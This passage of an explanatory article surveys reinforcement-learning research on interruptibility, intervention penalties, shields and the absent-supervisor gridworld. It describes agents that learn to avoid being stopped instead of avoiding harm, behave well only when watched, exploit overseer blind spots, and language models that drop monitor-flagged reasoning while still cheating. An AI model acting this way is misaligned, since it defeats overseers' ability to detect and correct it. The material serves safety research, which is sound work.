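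Orseau and Armstrong deal with the condition by making interruptions uncertain. When someone presses the button, the interruption takes effect with probability θ, which rises towards 1 during training. In one of their schedules, θ can be 1 − 1/√n on the nth visit to a state, while the agent explores at random with probability 1/√n. An interruption then works 90% of the time on the 100th visit and 99% of the time on the 10,000th.

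If the agent has four actions and tries the forbidden one only at random, that action gets through on the nth visit with probability 1/(4n). Over 10,000 visits, it gets through about 2.4 times on average, and the proof requires that this total keep growing without limit, however slowly. *Enter the Matrix* (2017) also notes that the result depends on this probability falling slowly enough. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), which extends the idea to several agents learning together, also makes Q-learning's result conditional on exploration.

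The guarantee holds only if the overseer sometimes lets the forbidden action through. That is acceptable when a warehouse robot would only get wet, but not when the action would cause a catastrophe, so the guarantee is unavailable in the cases where oversight matters most.

*Enter the Matrix* offers a way to interrupt an agent without teaching it that interruptions reduce its reward. Pressing the interrupt button moves the agent into a simulation, where it continues its task while the operator controls the real robot. This avoids the need for uncertain interruptions, but it requires a simulation good enough to stand in for the real task.

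### When the agent relies on being rescued

Unlike the warehouse robot, which lost reward when someone interrupted it, an unskilled driving agent gains reward when an expert takes over, because the expert drives better. Suppose the agent would earn 70 points on a route alone and the expert would earn 100. If the software credits the agent's proposed actions with the results of the expert's driving, the agent's best policy is to do something alarming at the start so that the expert drives the whole way. A penalty for the takeover removes this incentive only if it exceeds 30 points.

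Peng, Li and colleagues (2021) describe this problem in *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization*, where a trained expert policy takes over whenever the learner's action is too unlikely under that policy. They warn that without a limit on takeovers, the learner tends to act dangerously all the time, collecting a high reward under supervision but unable to finish the task alone. Their method, EGPO, therefore maximises reward subject to a limit on the number of steps per episode that the expert controls, and raises the penalty weight when the learner exceeds that limit.

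*HAIM-DRL* (2024) reports that when its researchers removed a similar mechanism from their driving system, the car tended to head straight for the edge of the road, where the human would take over. The HACO agent had done the same without its intervention cost.

In theory, EGPO should not need such a limit. It records the expert's executed actions and values the next state by what the learner's own policy would do there, much as virtual Sarsa does. An imminent expert takeover should therefore not make a state more attractive to the learner.

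Two features of the system probably explain the difference. EGPO adds a term to its training objective that raises the value of the expert's actions in states where the expert took over, which can make those states look better than they are. The expert also prevents the learner's worst actions, so the data don't include the outcomes of those actions. HIL-SERL's developers advise against long takeovers for a similar reason.

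An agent can also come to depend on an overseer without seeking its help, because it never had to learn to be safe. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tested this in a game where the agent controls a snake that has to avoid collisions. During training, some agents had a shield, a program that blocks actions it calculates to be too risky. Every 10,000 steps, the researchers ran 1,000 games without the shield. The agents trained without a shield did better in these games than all those trained with one.

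This was true even when agents lost 100 points for every blocked action. The researchers suggest that the penalty came too early. The shield blocked actions that might lead to a collision later, so the agent found it harder to connect the penalty with the danger than if it had crashed.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) also warns that an agent will be "overly reliant" on a shield if the shield is switched off suddenly. It proposes fading the shield out by applying it with a probability that falls over time. Orseau and Armstrong's schedule does the reverse, making interruptions more certain over time, but both let the agent experience actions that a perfect overseer would have blocked. The paper recommends fading mainly for shields that are stricter than necessary, where breaking a rule is unfortunate but not dangerous.

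## Do intervention penalties teach agents to avoid danger or to avoid being stopped?

An intervention penalty teaches an agent to avoid whatever makes the overseer step in. The agent learns to avoid danger only if the overseer intervenes when there is danger and does not interrupt good behaviour, and if the agent cannot escape the penalty by doing nothing. Otherwise, the agent can reduce interventions by causing harm that the overseer misses, giving up a sound approach that looks alarming, or never attempting the task.

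### Three routes for a delivery robot

In an invented example, a robot earns 10 points for delivering a parcel. It can go through a busy lobby, which is safe but makes its supervisor nervous enough to intervene on 20% of trips. It can cross a storeroom, where it damages the stock, but a shelf blocks the supervisor's view, so the supervisor intervenes on only 5% of trips. Or it can wait at the entrance, where nobody intervenes. Each intervention subtracts L points and has no other effect, so the robot still delivers the parcel. On average, the robot scores 10 − 0.2L by taking the lobby, 10 − 0.05L by taking the storeroom, and 0 by waiting.

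| Penalty L | Lobby (sound) | Storeroom (harmful) | Waiting | What the robot learns to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | Use either route |
| 10 | 8 | 9.5 | 0 | Cross the storeroom |
| 60 | −2 | 7 | 0 | Cross the storeroom |
| 250 | −40 | −2.5 | 0 | Wait |

Any positive penalty makes the storeroom route more attractive than the lobby route. If the penalty is above 50 points, waiting is also better than the lobby, and if it is above 200, waiting is better than both routes. A larger penalty cannot make the lobby the best option, because it only increases the storeroom's advantage.

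Better detection can make the robot prefer the lobby to the storeroom. If a camera in the storeroom raises the intervention rate there to 50%, a penalty of 10 leaves the storeroom worth 5 points and the lobby worth 8. The penalty still has to stay below 50, or the robot will prefer to wait.

Without a task reward, the lobby is worth −0.2L, the storeroom −0.05L and waiting 0, so waiting is the best option whenever the penalty L is positive. RLIF has no task reward, so it depends on an overseer who also interrupts the agent for idling, as its simulated overseer did.

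The overseer's mistakes do the most damage when they are more common on one route than the other. A supervisor who missed half the events on both routes would intervene on 10% of lobby trips and 2.5% of storeroom trips, which has the same effect as halving the penalty. But a blind spot on one route changes which route earns the most reward, as it did for the Road Runner agent in the corner of the screen. Similarly, in some experiments with language models, penalizing what a monitor flagged in a model's written reasoning led the model to leave the flagged content out and keep cheating.

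A small penalty does less harm if the sound route has some other advantage. If the lobby were worth 11 points because it is quicker, the robot would choose it over the storeroom until the penalty reached about 6.7. The small penalty that Iavorskaia and colleagues used in Res-HIL fits this reasoning. Their deduction for failed attempts also discourages waiting, as long as running out of time counts as failure.

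A large penalty is useful when the overseer intervenes under the right conditions. In Wagener and colleagues' half-cheetah experiment, it made the agent safer without the overseer but somewhat reduced its total reward.

### Why avoiding interventions leaves the task open

Pronovost and colleagues explain geometrically why an agent can avoid every intervention and still fail. They describe a policy by its visitation distribution, which lists the share of time it spends taking each action in each state, with later steps discounted. The intervention rate is then

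I(d) = Σ d(s, a) · φ(s, a),

where d(s, a) is the share of time and φ(s, a) is the probability that the overseer intervenes. If a lander spends 2% of its time falling fast near the ground, and the overseer intervenes on half of those steps and no others, the rate is 1%.

The distributions of all possible policies form a polytope, a solid with flat faces, usually in far more than three dimensions. The intervention rate varies linearly across this solid, so the policies with the lowest rate may correspond to a single corner, an edge or a whole face.

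If only one policy minimises interventions, avoiding them determines the agent's behaviour completely. But many policies may avoid them equally well. Suppose an overseer stops a lander only when it descends too fast near the ground. Neither landing gently nor hovering far above the ground triggers an intervention, but only landing completes the task.

Avoiding an intervention can require foresight. Cutting the engine at a great height may not trigger an intervention right away. But if it makes a fast descent near the ground unavoidable, and that descent would trigger one, a policy that avoids all interventions won't cut the engine there. To that extent, intervention penalties can teach an agent about the consequences of its actions as well as which individual actions are forbidden.

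When the policies on the face differ widely in task return, no fixed rule for choosing among them can suit every task. Pronovost and colleagues prove that whichever policy the rule picks, another policy on the face does better under some reward. Choosing the right policy for a task therefore requires information from a source other than the interventions.

RLIF's learning algorithm adds a bonus for varied actions, which in effect determines which intervention-avoiding behaviour the agent learns. As the bonus shrinks towards zero, the agent learns the most varied of these behaviours, and the objective has no term for landing. The proof assumes that some policy can avoid interventions entirely. If the bonus is too large, training can raise the intervention rate.

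### How RIFT uses earlier behaviour

Pronovost and colleagues propose a method called Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning (RIFT), which fills the gap with a prior policy. This is a policy that already knows something about the task, for example because it has copied demonstrations. RIFT maximises the discounted sum of

−φ(s, a) − ω · KL(π(s) ‖ π₀(s)).

The first term penalizes interventions. The second uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how much the new policy's action probabilities in a state differ from those of the prior policy, π₀. The weight ω sets how strongly RIFT preserves the earlier behaviour.

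For a single choice, the best policy under this objective has a simple form:

π(a) is proportional to π₀(a) · exp(−φ(a)/ω).

Each action's probability thus falls from its original value according to how often the action draws an intervention. In an invented example, ω is 0.1 and the lander chooses once among landing gently, hovering and descending fast. Overseer A interrupts half of the fast descents and nothing else. Overseer B interrupts half of the fast descents and 20% of the gentle landings.

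| Choice | Prior policy | RIFT, overseer A | Equal prior probabilities, overseer A | RIFT, overseer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land gently | 60% | 67% | 50% | 21% |
| Hover | 30% | 33% | 50% | 79% |
| Descend fast | 10% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Under overseer A, RIFT nearly eliminates fast descents and keeps the prior policy's two-to-one preference for landing over hovering. RLIF's bonus for variety amounts to equal prior probabilities, which give the lander no reason to prefer landing. Under overseer B, RIFT mostly hovers, because false alarms on gentle landings outweigh the prior policy's preference. A useful prior policy can therefore determine the choice between actions that the interventions don't distinguish, but it cannot fully protect a sound action that the overseer keeps interrupting.

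The software assigns rewards as RLIF does. It then uses a form of Q-learning that needs the prior policy's action probabilities but not the reward that produced them, so the prior policy can be learned by imitation.

Pronovost and colleagues prove that adjusting a prior policy in this way never makes interventions more frequent, and makes them less frequent unless their rate is already as low as possible. The proof does not guarantee that the agent will also perform the task, which depends on how much information about the task the prior policy contains.

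### What happened in the landing experiments

To choose realistic triggers, Pronovost and colleagues first trained an expert on the real task reward and plotted its flights in the simulated lander. They then programmed overseers to stop the lander when it entered conditions the expert never reached, such as descending too fast near the ground. The prior policies had copied the expert with varying success. The researchers removed the overseer for every test of success.

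Agents trained with either method learned to avoid interventions. RLIF agents did so by staying away from the ground, while RIFT agents learned to land. The RLIF agents' behaviour also varied considerably between training runs, as one would expect if many policies satisfy RLIF's objective equally well.

RIFT could fail where the oversight had gaps. Some overseers reacted only to the lander's horizontal behaviour, and RIFT's failures under them were crashes into the ground. These overseers had never stopped the lander for descending dangerously, so the lander's only protection was what the prior policy had learned.

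In other experiments, the researchers deliberately set the limit on vertical speed so strictly that it would have stopped the expert. RLIF again avoided the ground. RIFT learned to approach more slowly than either the expert or the prior policy, and sometimes circled round for a second attempt. RIFT could adapt because it was possible to land more gently without triggering the overseer. Overseer B in the example above leaves no such alternative.

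The researchers also tested errors in the overseer's timing and judgement, using an overseer that followed a value-based rule like RLIF's. A flight counted as successful if it earned at least 200 points of real task reward.

| Overseer | RLIF success | RIFT success |
|---|---|---|
| No added errors | 62–66% | 99% |
| Intervenes 64 steps late | 2% | 99% |
| Misses 80% of the steps it should stop | 31% | 99% |
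| Misses 99% of the steps it should stop | 20% | 95% |
| Raises a false alarm in 90% of flights | 67% | 91% |
| Raises a false alarm in 98% of flights | 43% | 78% |
| Raises a false alarm in 99% of flights | 59% | 61% |

RLIF's averages are uncertain by around 20 percentage points in most rows, so small differences between them mean little. RIFT's advantage is clear except in the last row. False alarms hurt RIFT more than missed interventions because each one ends the flight before the agent can learn much about landing.

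These results offer limited reassurance about human overseers because the added errors were random and so did not favour one way of flying over another. When 99% of bad steps are missed at random, the penalty is a hundred times weaker on average but still falls on bad steps. A supervisor who always misses the same kind of harm, or always interrupts the same sound manoeuvre, creates the problem in the three-route example. The experiments with horizontal triggers come closer to testing such consistent errors, and RIFT crashed in those experiments.

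Pronovost and colleagues also identified conditions under which their method fails or needs special care. Treating a stop as the true end of the task caused the collapse in success described earlier. A useless prior policy did less damage but gave no benefit. One trained only on the intervention signal succeeded almost half of the time, and RIFT barely changed that figure.

Performance can also collapse after intervention training for technical reasons unrelated to the overseer. In the simulated half-cheetah, performance fell sharply even with no intervention penalty, when the trained policy should have stayed close to the prior policy. The researchers suspect that the prior policy's mathematical form gave extreme actions too high a probability, and that fine-tuning then pushed the agent towards them. Replacing that form with a simpler bell-shaped distribution around the usual action solved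 the problem.

When the fine-tuning worked, the half-cheetah showed the same contrast as the lander. The RLIF runner bounced up and down and moved forward slowly, while the RIFT runner moved faster and more efficiently.

The evidence comes entirely from simulated tasks in which the overseers were programs that could only stop the agent. Training the lander took 2.5 million steps, which would take a person about 69 hours to watch at ten steps per second. The experiments show that an agent can avoid interventions without doing the task, but not how often this would happen with human supervisors.

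### When the distinction stops mattering

The agent's reasons for behaving safely matter much less if a reliable overseer will always be in place. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* describes a kind of filter that handles safety, so designers can train the agent only on the task.

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, trained quadrotor controllers behind a filter that simulates the vehicle's future path before approving an action. They subtracted a penalty from the reward for each correction:

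new reward = task reward − α · ‖proposed action − executed action‖².

In theory, the best policy never proposes an action that the filter would correct, because doing so would incur the penalty and the filter would change the action anyway. In practice, the weight α affects what the controller learns, and Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues acknowledge that the controller's proposals are not guaranteed to always be safe. They accept that the controller may come to depend on the filter, because they intend to keep the filter on.

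Training with the filter still has a practical benefit. A controller trained without it may keep trying to cross a limit and being stopped, which makes the flight jerky. On a real quadrotor, a controller trained with the filter followed its path more smoothly than one trained without it.

Human supervisors miss things and eventually leave. A learned Blocker can stay, but it may miss some dangerous actions. In both cases, researchers need to find out whether the agent has learned to avoid danger or to avoid being stopped.

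### Tests that separate the two lessons

An agent that avoids danger and one that avoids interventions behave identically wherever the overseer reliably stops dangerous actions. A useful test therefore has to separate danger from what triggers an intervention. For example, an overseer might stop fast descents only on the left of a landing pad, where the camera has a clear view, and also stop harmless flights over a painted line.

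| Situation in the test | Agent that avoids danger | Agent that avoids interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Fast descent on the left, stopped in training | Avoids it | Avoids it |
| Fast descent on the right, never stopped in training | Avoids it | Does it if it pays |
| Flight over the painted line, stopped in training | Does it if it is useful | Avoids it |
| Harmless flight elsewhere | Does it if it is useful | Does it if it is useful |

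Only the two middle rows distinguish an agent that avoids danger from one that avoids being stopped. Researchers should remove the overseer for the test, because an overseer who prevents a crash keeps them from seeing what the agent would have done. They then need to move the triggers while leaving the danger where it was, and count both accidents and completed tasks.

The intervention rate cannot replace these measurements, but researchers still rely on it. *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026), a paper on training robots to handle objects, uses the share of steps under human control as its main measure in one comparison. That share fell to near zero.

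Several studies have carried out parts of the full test:

| Study | Overseer removed | Triggers or danger moved | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pronovost and colleagues, lander | Yes | Different triggers in separate training runs | Task success |
| Wagener and colleagues, half-cheetah | Yes | No | Safety violations and return |
| *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, snake game | Yes | No | Performance over 1,000 games |
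| *AI Safety Gridworlds*, absent supervisor | In half of the episodes | Penalty present only with the supervisor | Hidden score for safety and task |
| *AI Safety Gridworlds*, lava | There was none | Safe crossing moved by one cell after training | Score for safety and task |

The snake experiment shows why removing the overseer matters. At the end of training, all the agents performed similarly with the shield on but differently without it.

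None of the five experiments trains an agent under one set of intervention triggers and then moves the triggers while leaving the danger in place. The lava test is similar, but it moves the danger and has no overseer, so it measures whether an agent detects a change in its surroundings.

### An agent that can see whether anyone is watching

The absent supervisor environment in *AI Safety Gridworlds* can measure whether an agent has learned to avoid danger or to avoid being stopped. A supervisor is present in a random half of the episodes, and the agent can see whether the supervisor is there. A shortcut to the goal crosses a forbidden tile. The agent loses 30 points for stepping on the tile when the supervisor is present and none otherwise, but a hidden performance score deducts 30 points in both cases.

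According to *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, the shortcut earns 47 points before any penalty and the long way round earns 41. The averages follow from these figures:

| Behaviour | Average reward the agent receives | Average hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| Always goes the long way | 41 | 41 |
| Always takes the shortcut | 32 | 17 |
| Takes the shortcut only when unsupervised | 44 | 29 |

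Behaving well only under supervision earns the most reward, so a reinforcement learner that finds all three strategies will choose that one. It can do so without understanding what a supervisor is, because it only needs to learn that the tile carries no penalty when a certain part of its observation looks different.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* suggests random inspections as one remedy. If the agent could not tell whether anyone was watching, the expected reward for the shortcut would be 47 minus 30 times the probability of an inspection. The long way would have a higher expected reward if the supervisor watched more than 20% of episodes. But this works only if the agent has no clue to the supervisor's presence.

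*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* ran a text version of this environment with language models. Before any training on the task, GPT-5-mini received an average reward of 28.1 and had a hidden score of 13.4. All four models tested tended to take the shortcut whether or not a supervisor was present, so this gap does not by itself show that GPT-5-mini was exploiting the supervisor's absence. The instructions did not explain the rewards, so the models had little reason to treat the tile as forbidden.

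The researchers then trained smaller Qwen2.5 models on the visible reward. The largest, with 14 billion parameters, reached a reward of about 40 and a hidden score of about 25, although its training stopped before it fully converged. An agent that always took the shortcut could earn only about 32 if the supervisor was present half of the time, so the model had probably learned to avoid the tile mainly when supervised.

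The paper attributes the unsafe behaviour to a lack of exploration, because the models settled on the shortcut before finding the safe route. Prompts that encouraged exploration only delayed this. But more exploration would not remove the incentive to depend on the supervisor, since that policy earns 44 points and the safe one earns 41.

In another environment from the same study, the agent had to reach a goal on an island. It lost a point per step, and the episode ended if it entered the water. Most of the trained models headed for the water, because failing quickly lost fewer points than wandering around. An agent that is struggling with its task can learn to seek an overseer's stop for the same reason.

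A good score can also mislead. In the off-switch task, Qwen3-235B-Thinking had a hidden score of 41.3 and appeared to accept being interrupted. Its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the interruption tile for an object to collect. It walked onto the tile and, after the shutdown, concluded that it had picked the object up. It would probably have behaved differently if the tile had looked different.

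### Linking feedback to harm instead of the overseer's presence

In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, a language model receives a simple warning after a dangerous step. In the absent supervisor task, the warning appears when a step lowers the hidden score by more than the visible reward, which happens when the model crosses the tile unsupervised. The model uses the warnings to rewrite its own list of rules after every three attempts.

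After three rounds with the warnings, Gemini 3 Flash had a hidden score of 41, the score for always taking the long way, in all three runs. But it also reached 41 in at least two of three runs when it reflected on the visible reward alone, so the warnings made little difference to its typical result. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a median hidden score of 25 with the warnings and 17 without them. The paper's text reports 41 for both models, but its results table supports this only for Gemini.

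The warnings also had to be accurate. In a separate test with Claude, the score fell from 41 to 17 once at least 20% of harmless steps triggered a warning. And the method requires a way to detect the harm while the supervisor is away, such as the storeroom camera in the delivery example.

When nobody can detect the harm, the software can at least avoid treating the lack of a penalty as approval. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) separates the reward an action deserves from the reward the agent sees. If a human supervisor leaves, the agent records the reward as unknown instead of zero, because the task has not changed. In the paper's example, an agent tries an action several times, never learns its outcome, assumes the worst and stops choosing it. A delivery robot built this way would avoid the unwatched storeroom, but also harmless places that nobody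 watches.

*Parenting* (2019) describes an agent that learns from human input and receives no feedback on actions the supervisor does not see. The researchers trained it with 50 queries in a gridworld where the supervisor was always present, then removed the supervisor. In 96 of 100 trials, the agent kept to the best route, and in the other four it ran into a wall. Because it had never trained without a supervisor, it could not have learned that the shortcut was no longer penalized.

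Both approaches require the software to detect when the supervisor is watching. If the supervisor looks away for a few seconds and the software does not detect it, it will still record those steps as free of penalty.
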